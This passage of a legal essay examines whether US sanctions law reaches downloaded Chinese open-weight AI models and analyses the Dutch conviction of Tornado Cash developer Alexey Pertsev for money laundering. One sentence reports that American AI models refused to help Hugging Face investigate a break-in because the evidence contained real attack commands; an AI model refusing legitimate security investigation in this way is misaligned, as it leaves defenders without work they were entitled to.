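Even if a foreign developer has an interest in a downloaded copy, IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials. The Fifth Circuit did not need to consider this exemption, which applies regardless of format or means of transmission. The statute's non-exhaustive examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks, artworks and news feeds.

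Congress created the exemption in 1988, largely to protect the trade in books and magazines from embargoed countries, and broadened it in 1994. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied partly on the exemption to block President Trump's IEEPA restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, because stopping the app would indirectly stop people from exchanging videos and other informational materials across borders. President Biden revoked Trump's orders before any appeals court had ruled on the exemption.

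The wording of the exemption plausibly covers published weights. Weights are files of numbers that people download, often for free, and Congress did not limit the exemption to printed material. The counterargument is that people run weights to get work done rather than read or watch them, and a model that writes malware seems very different from a book or a film. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers weights, which is a separate question from whether the Constitution protects them as speech.

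OFAC's regulations limit the exemption to material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction, and they exclude substantive alterations. Downloading a finished model would therefore be easier to defend than paying a sanctioned developer to build the next one or commissioning a special version.

The exemption also applies only to powers that the president takes from IEEPA. It does not stop Congress from restricting models by another law.

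### What the government had done by December 2026

Sanctions under IEEPA were only one proposal. Members of Congress had already linked sanctions to distillation. Bloomberg Law's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would require the government to consider sanctioning offenders in China and Russia. After Kimi K3 appeared, officials suggested a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A group of 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, urged the administration not to restrict such models.

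No sanctions on Moonshot appear to have followed by early December. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation either. Other measures had gone further:

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on copies already in the United States | Position in early December 2026 |
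|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions on a developer | Dealings with the company and its property | Copies keep running, but using them may be unlawful if the developer still has an interest | Threatened in July, apparently not imposed |
| Entity List | Exports to the company | None | Applies to Zhipu, but apparently not to Moonshot |
| Limits on overseas computing | Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad | None | In force since 19 November |
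| Federal purchasing bans | What the government and its suppliers may use | Some users would have to remove them | Before Congress |

The Commerce Department's Entity List requires suppliers to get a licence, which is usually hard to obtain, before they send a listed company US technology. It does not ban the company's own products. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its models. In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face used one of them, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to investigate a break-in, after American models had refused to help because the evidence contained real attack commands.

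The government has been cautious about blacklisting more developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek in 2025. The administration held back to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing. It did list a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba in November 2026, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) explained that officials were worried about the diversion of chips. The listing was not a punishment for publishing models.

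Controls on computing power have probably had more effect on Chinese developers than the threat of sanctions. The new Commerce Department rule makes it harder for them to use advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. These measures can delay future models, but they don't remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

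American export controls also treat published weights differently from weights a company keeps private. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explained that a rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, the Trump administration decided to rescind that rule and not to enforce it. In June 2026, however, it issued the order that led Anthropic to disable two hosted models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export law. No order could have disabled weights that a company had already published, so an American developer's exposure to export controls comes mostly before release.

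Congress can avoid the property question by controlling what the government buys. A pending bill, H.R. 10670, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software that relies on them. A provision in the Senate's defence bill goes further by covering models made from restricted ones by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The Defense Department can refuse to use such a model without proving that Moonshot owns any part of it, but neither proposal would stop a private company with no government business from using these models.

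Just Security recommended another route for companies that accuse Chinese developers of stealing their technology. The companies can file a complaint asking the US International Trade Commission to exclude infringing imports. That route has a problem similar to the one in *Van Loon*. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), another federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical goods but not digital files sent electronically. The files in that case were models of patients' teeth, and the same objection would apply to a downloaded AI model.

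Beijing may limit the supply of open-weight models itself. Uren reported in July that Chinese officials, who had previously supported open release, were considering export restrictions on new models. They could order a Chinese company not to publish its next model, which Washington cannot do directly. But they would have no more power than the US Treasury over the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

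## Who commits the offence when software runs by itself

Alexey Pertsev never held the stolen Ether, and from May 2020 he could not have stopped a thief from putting it into a pool or taking it out. The American government lost its sanctions case because the makers no longer controlled the pools, but a Dutch court convicted Pertsev despite that lack of control. He told his judges that he could not comprehend "the fact that I am responsible for abuse of Tornado Cash by someone else", according to DL News, a cryptocurrency news site.

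The Court of East Brabant held, in effect, that the developer Alexey Pertsev had laundered the money himself. The judges reasoned that the law defines concealing criminal money by its effect, and that a person can commit the offence without controlling the money. Tornado Cash had that effect because its makers had designed it to, so the court considered them perpetrators rather than helpers.

### Concealment as an effect

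Article 420bis of the Dutch Criminal Code describes two kinds of money laundering. One is acquiring, possessing, transferring, converting or using criminal proceeds. The other is concealing or disguising facts about them, such as where they came from, where they went, and who owns or holds them. Prosecutors charged Pertsev only with concealing and disguising.

The article does not list the acts that count as concealment. The judges concluded from the legislative history that the effect of an act is decisive. The act must aim to obscure one of the listed facts and be suitable for doing so, but it need not hide that fact completely. It is enough to prevent others from establishing the origin or the owner with any certainty. A pool does this well, because nobody watching the ledger can tell which withdrawal is the thief's.

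The judges also held that concealment does not require control of the money. Possessing or transferring something requires control over it, but the article also punishes anyone who hides who possesses the proceeds, and in that case the possessor is someone else. The prosecutor, Martine Boerlage, had likewise called Pertsev's lack of personal control over the stolen cryptocurrency "irrelevant", DL News reported.

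This part of the judgment is convincing. An accountant who writes false invoices to explain a drug dealer's cash conceals its origin even if she never handles it. In that example, however, the accountant clearly wrote the invoices. An effect-based definition determines what counts as concealment, but not whose act caused it when several people contributed.

### Who does the hiding

Pertsev's lawyers argued that only the user launders money, by misusing the software. The judges answered that Tornado Cash itself breaks the link between deposit and withdrawal, so it is more than the user's tool. They added that the user might also be guilty, for example of transferring stolen Ether. In the unofficial English translation, they wrote that different "persons and/or instruments can be guilty" of laundering the same thing.

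Judith de Boer, a Dutch criminal lawyer who now represents Pertsev in his appeal, criticised this step two days after the verdict. In *Tornado Cash: The developer as co-perpetrator of money laundering* (2024), she argued that only people and, in some situations, legal entities can commit crimes. She reasoned that the driver, not the car, causes an accident, and that Tornado Cash likewise does nothing until somebody makes a deposit.

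She is right about the wording, since an instrument cannot be guilty of anything, but the judges could have reached the same result without it. A man who sets a trap injures whoever walks into it, even if he is asleep at the time. A court could likewise hold that the founders used a program to conceal the stolen Ether. But unlike a trap, a pool needs a second wrongdoer, because it conceals criminal money only if a criminal decides to use it.

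The users also do more than the judges acknowledged. Anna, the user in the earlier example, makes the secret note on her own device, decides when to withdraw and picks the new address. Other depositors provide the crowd in which she hides. But her device is running the founders' software, and a thief who uses it needs no skill at concealment. The judges stressed this at sentencing, writing that the program fully relieves the criminal user of the work.

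At Dutch Blockchain Week 2026, de Boer offered two more comparisons, according to the DeFi Education Fund. The first was a phishing email sent to tens of thousands of people. De Boer asked whether the email is the criminal, and whether the host or developer of the email system should answer for it. De Boer also asked whether police would storm a car manufacturer's office because robbers had escaped in one of its cars.

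The comparisons with email and a getaway car are both weaker than they look. A phishing email deceives people because of what the criminal wrote in it, and the same system also carries harmless messages. A thief who uses a pool brings only the money, and the software conceals its trail. Driving a car is not in itself robbery, but obscuring the trail of stolen money is what article 420bis forbids.

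A better comparison would be an unattended machine that resprays any car and fits new number plates without checking who owns it. Few people would treat the machine's owner like an ordinary car manufacturer. But the thief still decides to bring in a stolen car, so a court would have to explain why the machine's owner counts as disguising the car himself rather than helping the thief to do it.

The blogger J.P. Koning thought the court was right to look past the automation. In *I didn't launder the cash, your honor. The robot did* (Moneyness, 2024), he pointed out that heads of laundering operations have long used underlings to keep their distance from dirty money. If automation were a defence, a professional launderer could escape liability just by programming robots to handle the cash. But unlike Koning's launderer, who takes on clients, the founders of Tornado Cash did not choose their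 users, and de Boer stressed that they had no interaction with the criminals who deposited funds.

Koning also drew on the case of Jonathan Wild, who dominated London's trade in stolen goods in the 1710s. England had made it a crime in 1692 to accept stolen goods knowingly, so Wild never handled them and instead arranged for thieves to return them to their owners for a reward. Parliament closed the gap with a new law in 1718, and a court condemned Wild under it in 1725. Koning sees this as how the law should keep up with criminals. The example also counts against the Dutch judges, because they applied an existing offence to a new kind of conduct, whereas Parliament changed the law to catch Wild.

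### From maker to perpetrator

Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov were the three largest contributors to the source code. They worked through their own company, presented themselves as the project's management, and stayed closely involved after the launch. The judges called them the "conceivers, makers, and operators" of Tornado Cash, held them responsible for the consequences of its operation, and therefore concluded that Pertsev was a perpetrator of the laundering.

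That conclusion needs another step, because the manufacturer of a faulty heater may be responsible for the fire it causes without being an arsonist. Dutch criminal law has a test, known as functional perpetration, for treating someone as the perpetrator of an act he did not physically carry out. The criminal law professor Wolswijk (2024) quotes the test, which goes back to a 1954 Supreme Court case about a trader whose employee had filled in false export forms for iron wire.

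The formula requires that the accused had the power to decide whether the forbidden act took place, and that he accepted that act or similar ones. Failing to take reasonable care to prevent the act counts as accepting it. *De functioneel dader als overtreder in het bestuursrecht* describes two rulings of May 2023 in which the Netherlands' highest general administrative court adopted this criminal-law formula for people who had not physically committed a violation.

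The translated judgment against Pertsev does not mention this test, and the first condition would have been hard to meet. Until May 2020 the founders could have frozen a pool, so they arguably had the power to decide whether it paid a thief. They lost that power almost two years before the Ether from the Axie Infinity theft entered Tornado Cash, between 5 April and 19 May 2022. The indictment put the amount at 175,100 Ether, nearly a third of the total in the charge.

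Prosecutors could answer that the founders had the necessary power in May 2020, when they could still decide whether the pools would serve everyone, and used it to make that decision permanent. This argument stretches a test that the Supreme Court developed for a businessman who could have stopped his employee. Prosecutors could also argue that the founders still controlled the official website and, for a time, the relayer system, so they had some power over the thieves who used either one. This argument fits the test better, but prosecutors would have to show which thieves did so.

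L33tz wrote in her report on the appeal preparations that prosecutors must prove Pertsev could control, stop or modify the service. The trial judges did not require this proof, but appeal judges might if they apply the Supreme Court's formula.

### An inability of the makers' own choosing

The defence presented Pertsev, in the judges' words, as "a powerless and helpless third party". The judges rejected this because he had helped make himself powerless. According to DL News' *Pertsev's guilty verdict in Tornado Cash case*, the presiding judge, Henrieke Slaar, told him, "The characteristics of the smart contracts are the conscious choices of you as developers." She said that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that in.

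The idea behind this is sound. A driver who cuts his own brake cable cannot defend himself by saying that he was unable to stop. If the law accepted that defence, a launderer could avoid liability by giving up his ability to shut the software down.

But the driver in this example was already driving, so his inability to stop is a bad excuse for something he is plainly doing. Pertsev's inability to stop a pool from paying a thief is a bad excuse only if he himself conceals stolen money whenever that happens. Otherwise he has nothing to excuse, and the missing off switch only explains why he did not prevent other people's crimes. The argument that he made himself unable to stop the program can therefore defeat a defence, but it cannot prove that the program's acts were his.

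The argument also assumes that the founders had a duty to keep some control. Pertsev said the team had learned from legal advice that US financial regulation did not require them to build in compliance measures. The judges thought it irrelevant whether Tornado Cash was a regulated financial institution, because nobody may launder money. That is true, but it does not establish what control an unregulated developer has to keep. The power the founders gave up in May 2020 would also have let them steal from their users.

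The judges also did not specify which safeguard would have been enough. A switch that froze a whole pool would have locked up honest depositors' money along with the thieves'. A filter would have needed a reliable, current list of stolen funds. Koning would let developers create and profit from a privacy tool as long as they made a genuine effort to screen out dirty money, but the judges gave no such assurance.

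Tuminelli, Pieper and Van Valkenburgh (2025) took the objection further in *Expert Report of Coin Center and DeFi Education Fund*, the two advocacy groups' report for Pertsev's appeal. They argued that the court's theory would require the maker of any tool to foresee and prevent every misuse, and to shut the tool down the same day if one criminal still got through. Their example was a payments app that somebody uses to launder money while its developers keep fixing bugs.

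This goes too far. The judges had found that concealment was a core activity of Tornado Cash, that money from 36 hacks had gone through it, and that its makers had built no effective barrier against this. They were not dealing with one criminal who had slipped past reasonable checks. The reasoning also depends on an offence that consists of concealing, so a developer whose software helps with burglaries would not become a burglar under article 420bis. Still, the judgment leaves developers of privacy software unsure how much protection against misuse is enough.

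De Boer's hardest question for the court was whether somebody should "in eternity" be responsible for what other people do with code that nobody can change. She asked it because the pools kept running while Pertsev was in prison. The judges did not have to answer, because the indictment covered only the period up to his arrest on 10 August 2022. But the pools worked the next morning exactly as he had designed them, and if design alone makes him responsible, he is also responsible for what other people did with them after his arrest.

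A court could reasonably limit a developer's liability by looking at what he did and what he knew at the time. He would answer for launching, improving and promoting the software, but a theft years after he left would not make him guilty of laundering again. The judges came close to this when they wrote that Pertsev could have distanced himself by ceasing to promote Tornado Cash and pointing out its misuse. However, they were discussing whether he had accepted the risk of laundering, and they did not say that leaving would have ended his responsibility for the pools.

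### The founders as co-perpetrators

The judges found that Pertsev, Storm and Semenov had worked together closely and consciously throughout the indictment period, and described this as joint execution of the laundering.

There is plenty of evidence that the founders worked together on the software, but it is less clear that this amounted to laundering money together. De Boer thinks the judges treated Tornado Cash as the launderer because they could not show that the founders had collaborated with the thieves. If the program did the laundering, the judges only had to show collaboration among the people who had made it.

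Supplying a thief with the means to hide his loot looks more like aiding than co-perpetration. Since a leading ruling in 2014, the Dutch Supreme Court has required lower courts to distinguish clearly between the two and explain how the evidence meets the conditions for co-perpetration. A Dutch criminal court can convict a person only of what the indictment alleges, and Pertsev's alleged only that he had laundered money, alone or with others. The judges would have had to acquit him if they had decided that the founders merely helped.

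### Token holders and the shield for intermediaries

The judges found that giving votes to TORN holders did not relieve Pertsev of responsibility, because no vote could alter the pools and the founders had not really given up control of the rest of Tornado Cash.

If a founder gave away his tokens, stopped work and let strangers run the project, the second of these reasons would no longer apply to him, but the first still would. The judges wrote that the first reason "alone" was enough to prevent any shift in responsibility, so on that view a founder can never pass on responsibility for code he has made unchangeable.

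The defence had also tried to stop the case before the judges reached any of these questions. Article 54a of the Criminal Code, as it stood from March 2019 to September 2023, protected intermediaries that transmit or store other people's data. Prosecutors could order such an intermediary to make criminal data inaccessible. If it obeyed, they could not prosecute it for a crime committed through its service. Pertsev had never received an order, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors should have issued one before charging him.

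Parliament created this protection to support freedom of expression. A hosting company that fears prosecution for its customers' messages will remove lawful material, so the law allowed it to wait for an order. The judges thought Pertsev evidently did not offer a communication service, or process and store data for one. They also could not see what data he should have made inaccessible.

The result seems right, since Ethereum's network, not the founders, carried the transactions. But it is in some tension with the rest of the judgment. When the judges denied Pertsev the protection that the law gives to companies that carry other people's messages, they described him as someone who had developed software and made it available online. When they found him guilty, they also described him as an operator. The two descriptions are compatible, because a person can operate something other than a communication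 service. Together, though, they make a developer answer for what users do with his software as if he ran it, without that protection.

### Liability for publishing and liability for continuing

Some lawyers and journalists have understood the judgment to mean that Pertsev is guilty because he published software that conceals money and that nobody can stop. Others have understood it to mean that he is guilty because he also kept building the project, ran it and profited from it while criminals were using it.

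Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, who co-wrote the report for the appeal with two others, wrote on the day of the verdict that under the ruling a person can be criminally responsible "merely for inventing a crypto system". He contrasted this with the New York case against Storm, which focused on the defendants' continuing activities. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* quoted his comment. Bitcoin Magazine's *Developing Financial Privacy Tools Was Today Criminalized by the Dutch Court* reported both grounds for liability, saying that the judges saw Tornado Cash as a business run by the founders' company, PepperSec, and then that releasing the software without preventive measures was reason enough to convict.

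The judgment contains support for each:

| What the judges found | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Tornado Cash works as its makers conceived it | Liability for publishing |
| The makers chose to make the pools unchangeable | Liability for publishing |
| A vote of token holders could not shift responsibility for the pools | Liability for publishing |
| The founders acted as management and stayed closely involved | Liability for continuing |
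| Pertsev went on developing the relayer software, which thieves used in at least two hacks | Liability for continuing |
| TORN gave him a financial interest in other people's use | Liability for continuing |
| The team sent victims a standard message that it could do nothing for them | Liability for continuing |

Suppose a developer had launched the pools in 2019, given up control in May 2020 and never worked on the project again. He would be guilty of laundering the Axie Infinity money in 2022 if publishing the software is enough for the offence and he had accepted the risk of such laundering when he published it, but not if the offence requires continuing involvement.

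The narrower view describes the case better. Pertsev kept working on Tornado Cash after publishing it, and the judges relied on that later work repeatedly, so they never had to decide whether publishing alone would have been enough for a conviction. But they attributed the pools' concealment to him mostly because of the pools' design. That reasoning would apply almost unchanged to the developer who left in 2020, so Van Valkenburgh's alarm was reasonable.

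The evidence for the narrower view also has a gap. A better website doesn't help a thief who contacts the pools directly. If Pertsev is guilty because of his later work, prosecutors ought to show that this work helped to conceal the Ether in the indictment. The judges established that thieves used relayers in two of the 36 hacks, though one of these was the Axie Infinity theft, by far the largest. The defence objects that the evidence about the website comes from a single relayer. That objection could matter a great deal if guilt depends on continuing involvement, but hardly at all if publishing the pools was enough.

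An earlier Dutch case fits the narrower view more easily. In 2021 a Rotterdam court convicted the founder of Ennetcom, a supplier of encrypted phones, of habitual money laundering and taking part in a criminal organisation. Oerlemans (2022), in *Oprichter van cryptotelefoonaanbieder Ennetcom veroordeeld*, explains that Ennetcom's customers sent encrypted messages on BlackBerry phones with special software, and that police secured 3.7 million messages from a server in Canada. Because Ennetcom was an ongoing business with customers and infrastructure, its founder's conviction is little help in deciding whether a person who publishes a program and leaves commits an offence.

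Even liability for publishing might not reach everyone who writes code. A reader asked Koning what would have happened if Pertsev had only posted the source code on GitHub and a stranger had put it on the blockchain. Koning, who otherwise supported the verdict, thought a laundering charge would probably fall on the stranger, as long as Pertsev had not worked with him or collected royalties. The Dutch judges did not have to consider this because the founders had both written the pools and put them into operation.

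### The sentence and the appeal

The judges imposed the 64 months in prison that the prosecutor had asked for, less the time Pertsev had already spent in detention. His lawyers had argued only for acquittal. Habitual money laundering carries a maximum of eight years in the Netherlands. The maximum for aiding an offence is a third lower, so 64 months would have been the longest prison sentence possible if the court had convicted him of aiding instead.

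The court also confiscated most of the assets investigators had found. These were a balance of €1,026,440 at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about €212,000 in the digital currency Tether, 388,359 TORN worth about €629,000, €36,449 in a Swiss bank account, and a Porsche. The judges held that Pertsev had obtained all of this through the crime. They found no link between the crime and other assets worth about €160,000, including Tornado Cash notes and private keys on his MacBook. They ordered the return of these assets, but he did not get them back because of a separate seizure.

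Koning thought a lighter sentence might have been appropriate, because Pertsev and his colleagues seemed to have blundered into the crime partly out of ideological commitment. The judges, however, wrote that Pertsev had used the ideology as a cover for evading the law and had enriched himself in the process.

Pertsev's appeal is before the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch. He was denied release in July 2024 but got bail in February 2025, according to DL News' *Alexey Pertsev's lawyer says 'decentralised nature' of Tornado Cash*. His lawyer, De Boer, told the site that European privacy law protects financial privacy, and that the American ruling against the sanctions showed that the software has legitimate uses. The ruling gives her little direct help, because it interpreted a US statute about property. Tuminelli and her co-authors called the legal issues in Coin Center's sanctions case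 "completely different" from those in Pertsev's.

The defence may have more success disputing the facts. At the preparatory hearing in 2025 it argued that prosecutors had relied mainly on media reports to prove the 36 hacks, and that each hack should be supported by a conviction or at least a statement from a victim. The trial judges had applied a lower standard, holding that prosecutors need not prove who committed the original crime, when or where. The defence also said that the amounts the public ledger showed at some addresses did not match the government's figures. An expert witness attributed the difference to tracing software that had grouped several addresses together. The appeal court was due to decide on 2 October 2025 whether the defence could examine that software.

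## Accepting a known risk as criminal intent

Pertsev said he had built Tornado Cash to give honest people privacy and had never meant to help criminals. The judges could convict him even if they believed this, because Dutch law also treats a person as acting intentionally if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance that a crime will result. This is called conditional intent (*voorwaardelijk opzet*). In a laundering case, the accused must at least have accepted a considerable chance that the money came from a crime.

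### Chance, knowledge and acceptance

Conditional intent requires a considerable chance, knowledge of that chance and conscious acceptance of it. In May 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court explained that this means a real possibility that is not improbable in the circumstances. Judges assess the chance from general experience, not against a fixed percentage.

A person can accept a result without wanting it. *Mishandeling tijdens een voetbalwedstrijd* (Wolswijk, 2019) annotates a September 2018 Supreme Court ruling on an assault during a football match. The court upheld a finding that a player had consciously accepted the considerable chance of hitting his opponent and bringing him down, and it applied the same test it would have applied off the pitch.

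A driver who knows that overtaking is dangerous but trusts that he will get past safely is negligent, even if his trust is foolish. In 1996, the Supreme Court overturned a finding of intent against a Porsche driver who had caused a fatal head-on collision. He had broken off several earlier attempts to overtake, and a crash could easily have killed him too, so he had probably expected to get past safely.

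A person can also be negligent without noticing the risk. The Hague Court of Appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025) convicted a man of negligent laundering over a rucksack containing €54,500, because he should at least reasonably have suspected that the money came from crime. He received 77 days in prison, 35 of them suspended.

| State of mind | Attitude to the money's criminal origin | Maximum prison sentence for laundering |
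|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to hide criminal money | Six years, or eight if habitual |
| Conditional intent | Knows of a considerable chance and accepts it | Six years, or eight if habitual |
| Conscious negligence | Knows of the risk but trusts that the money is clean | Two years |
| Unconscious negligence | Does not notice the risk but should | Two years |

Prosecutors can prove a considerable chance and still lose because they cannot prove that the defendant accepted it. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal Arnhem-Leeuwarden acquitted a man accused of laundering about €9,316, or of helping to launder it, after he had given his bank card, PIN and login details to someone he knew well. *Geen voorwaardelijk opzet op witwassen ondanks aanmerkelijke kans* (2026), a notice of the ruling from the Dutch news aggregator Drimble, reports that the judges acquitted him despite the considerable chance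 because some facts pointed away from acceptance ("contra-indications").

Pertsev's lawyers argued that his case had contra-indications too. Prosecutors had prepared for that argument by alleging in the indictment that he knew the Ether came from crime or at least should reasonably have suspected it. If the appeal judges reject conditional intent, they could therefore still convict him of negligent laundering, but the maximum sentence would be well below the 64 months he received.

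### The money from 36 hacks

The 535,809 Ether in the indictment came from 36 hacks, ranging from 1,971 Ether to the 175,100 stolen from Axie Infinity. The four largest account for nearly two-thirds of the total. Because the biggest Ether pool takes only 100 Ether per deposit, the thieves must have made more than 5,300 deposits.

The Court of East Brabant's wider estimate, which included smaller and undisclosed hacks, was $2.2 billion, or almost 30% of all the Ether deposited. This implies total deposits of about $7.5 billion, so the $1.2 billion in the indictment was roughly a sixth of the total.

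The defence put more weight on the other 70%. Tuminelli and colleagues cited the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis for the view that people used Tornado Cash primarily for legitimate purposes. They also cited a sample of $95.8 million in cryptocurrency donations to pro-Ukrainian causes, of which about 1.8%, or $1.7 million, had passed through mixers. This shows that some users were honest but does little to offset a criminal share of almost 30%.

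Pertsev's lawyers have disputed the tracing behind these figures. According to an attendee's account of the preparatory hearing, reported by L33tz, they had received only a spreadsheet without transaction hashes, the identifiers needed to look up each payment on the public ledger. They asked for a government licence to Chainalysis's software so they could retrace the money themselves. Prosecutors replied that the software had only guided the investigation, which would mean they did not have to disclose how it works. The prosecutors also said that Chainalysis groups addresses only for Bitcoin, which is hard to reconcile with an expert's testimony that it had grouped addresses in this case.

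In a 2022 ruling in a case about more than 62,000 bitcoin, the appeal court in The Hague considered how reliable such grouping and labelling are. Oerlemans and Helwegen annotated the ruling. In the United States, a judge accepted Chainalysis's tracing in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, and refused the defence access to the software because it was a trade secret.

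Pertsev's lawyers also argue that prosecutors must show that each of the 36 incidents was a crime under Dutch law. Some may have been exploits, in which someone uses a flaw in a smart contract to withdraw money that the program lets them take. The trial judges classified all 36 as theft with false keys, which need not be physical.

At trial, the defence wanted the judges to use a six-step test that Dutch courts apply when nobody can identify the original crime. Under this test, suspicious circumstances can require the accused to explain where the money came from. An opinion from the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2015), the office of the Supreme Court's advocates-general, describes a typical example in which police found €39,520 in a plastic shopping bag and a note of that amount on the sole of the suspect's sandal. The judges refused to use the test for Pertsev because they could already link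 the Ether to specific hacks. The test would have suited him poorly anyway, since he had never held the Ether and could hardly explain its origin.

A successful challenge to the tracing could remove some hacks from the case. It would do less to weaken the finding of a considerable chance, because the four largest hacks alone accounted for about 342,000 Ether deposited in the pools.

### Warnings, chats and requests for help

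The judges first considered what anyone working on mixers could have known. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, had reported in 2014 that criminals used mixers to launder cryptocurrency. The Dutch Financial Intelligence Unit had listed the use of a mixer as an indicator of laundering since August 2017. The judges thought these warnings applied to Tornado Cash because it serves the same purpose as older mixers, although it does not mix coins in the same way.

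The judges then turned to what Pertsev himself knew. He took part in chat groups that discussed news of the hacks and the arrival of stolen Ether in Tornado Cash. Police services and private parties had sent messages to his phone asking for help with stolen Ether. He also admitted that he had known of articles about criminal deposits, and he knew that exchanges might treat coins from Tornado Cash as a red flag.

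The most damaging conversation, between the founders Pertsev, Storm and Semenov, showed that they knew about the Axie Infinity theft before the stolen Ether began passing through Tornado Cash in April 2022. This was knowledge of a specific theft, rather than of the general danger described in an official warning about mixers.

The investigators' choice of hacks made Pertsev's knowledge easier to prove. Every hack in the indictment had been in the news, and some of the articles mentioned Tornado Cash. Including small or secret thefts would have produced a larger total, but prosecutors would have had more trouble showing that Pertsev could have known about those thefts.

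The requests for help are good evidence that the founders knew of the risk, but their reply is weaker evidence that they accepted it. They sent victims and investigators a standard message saying that they could do nothing, and the judges called Pertsev's attitude complacent. But even a founder horrified by the thefts could not have recovered the Ether, although he might have offered other help or stopped promoting the software.

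The judges inferred that Pertsev had accepted the risk mainly from his continued work on Tornado Cash. He and his colleagues kept improving the pools, the website and the relayers, and almost every step made users harder to trace. At sentencing, the judges went further and called the tool "inherently intended for criminals", in the unofficial translation. The District Court of Oost-Brabant wrote more cautiously in its own English summary that Tornado Cash "suits criminal use". The first description sounds like a finding of purpose, but the conviction required only conditional intent.

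### Two weak safeguards

In June 2020 the team introduced a compliance tool that lets users prove where their withdrawn coins came from. If Anna sends Ether to an exchange that asks about its source, she can use the tool to show her original deposit. Tornado Cash cannot produce this proof for her because it does not have the information.

The judges gave the tool no weight as a contra-indication. A thief would not use it, and would sell the coins somewhere that did not ask where they came from. Tuminelli and colleagues saw more value in it. Anyone can tell that coins have come out of a Tornado Cash pool, so banks and exchanges can flag them and demand an explanation, much as a bank might question a large cash deposit.

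The tool could therefore have made stolen Ether harder to spend, and the judges were too quick to dismiss it as no obstacle to criminals. But it did not stop the pools from concealing where the Ether came from, which was the offence in the indictment. It also doesn't show that Pertsev expected thieves to stay away, and if anything it suggests the opposite, because users would need to prove their coins were clean only if other coins were not.

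The team announced the website's sanctions screen on 15 April 2022, ten days after Ether from the Axie Infinity hack began arriving. The screen did little to help Pertsev's defence because he admitted he had known beforehand that it would not stop hackers. A safeguard can show that someone trusted a crime would not happen, as the Porsche driver trusted that he would overtake safely, but only if that person believed the safeguard would work.

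A developer who installs a weak filter and sincerely believes in it may be merely negligent, while one who installs it knowing its limits may have conditional intent. The law has a reason to treat them differently, because only the second knows that the crime will probably happen anyway. But the distinction also gives developers an incentive to avoid learning or admitting a filter's limits, and a developer who wants to reduce some misuse should not be worse off for being honest about what a filter can do. The fairer reading is that Tornado Cash's screen neither proved nor disproved that its developers accepted the risk.

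By April 2022 the founders had no effective way to safeguard the existing pools. The judges faulted Pertsev for not having built in a safeguard and noted that he had never reported the criminal deposits to the authorities.

### Legal advice and acting openly

Pertsev's lawyers also relied on the advice that US financial regulation did not require the team to build in compliance measures. Pertsev believed he had no duty to report criminal deposits either. Tuminelli and colleagues similarly wrote for the appeal that only regulated financial businesses have a duty to check their customers.

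The judges considered the advice irrelevant. Dutch law can excuse a person who reasonably relied on authoritative advice that his conduct was lawful, but the advice Pertsev described concerned financial regulation, not the Dutch offence of concealing criminal money. It also had little bearing on whether he expected criminal deposits, because a lawyer can tell a client that he need not ask where money came from without giving him any reason to think it is legitimate.

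Pertsev had also worked publicly as one of the developers, under his own name. His lawyers argued that a man who accepted laundering would have hidden his identity. The judges replied that acting on an ideology, even openly, does not put anyone above the law.

Pertsev's openness about his work is better evidence that he thought it was legal. Under Dutch law, however, a person can act intentionally without knowing that the act is illegal. The judges had to decide what he believed about the Ether, and working in public did not make Tornado Cash less likely to receive stolen Ether.

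### One deposit or all of them

The judges concluded that there was a significant chance that Ether deposited in Tornado Cash came from crime. They did not specify whether the chance had to be significant for each deposit or only for the deposits taken together, and the answer can decide a case.

Suppose each deposit has a 1% chance of being criminal, which few people would call considerable. If the deposits are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred deposits is criminal is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a thousand deposits, it is more than 99.99%.

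If the chance of a crime across all uses were enough, the makers of almost any popular product would meet this part of the test. A company that sells millions of kitchen knives can be practically certain that someone will use one to hurt another person. The same would be true of the developer of a widely downloaded AI model. Judges can avoid this result by asking how likely each use is to be criminal, or at least what share of all use is criminal.

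Tornado Cash probably fails that stricter test too. If almost 30% of the Ether was stolen, there was a real possibility, under the Supreme Court's definition, that any given Ether came from a hack. Even the indictment's figure of one-sixth might be enough.

These figures are shares of the money, though, not of the number of deposits. The thieves mostly used the 100-Ether pool, so a deposit of 0.1 Ether was much less likely to be criminal. The figures also run up to Pertsev's arrest in August 2022 and do not show what the share was in May 2020, when the founders gave up control. Appeal judges could make the finding more precise by asking prosecutors for the criminal share in each pool and each year.

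### Knowledge that came too late

Criminal intent must exist at the time of the act. A shopkeeper who sells a knife does not become guilty by later learning that the customer stabbed someone.

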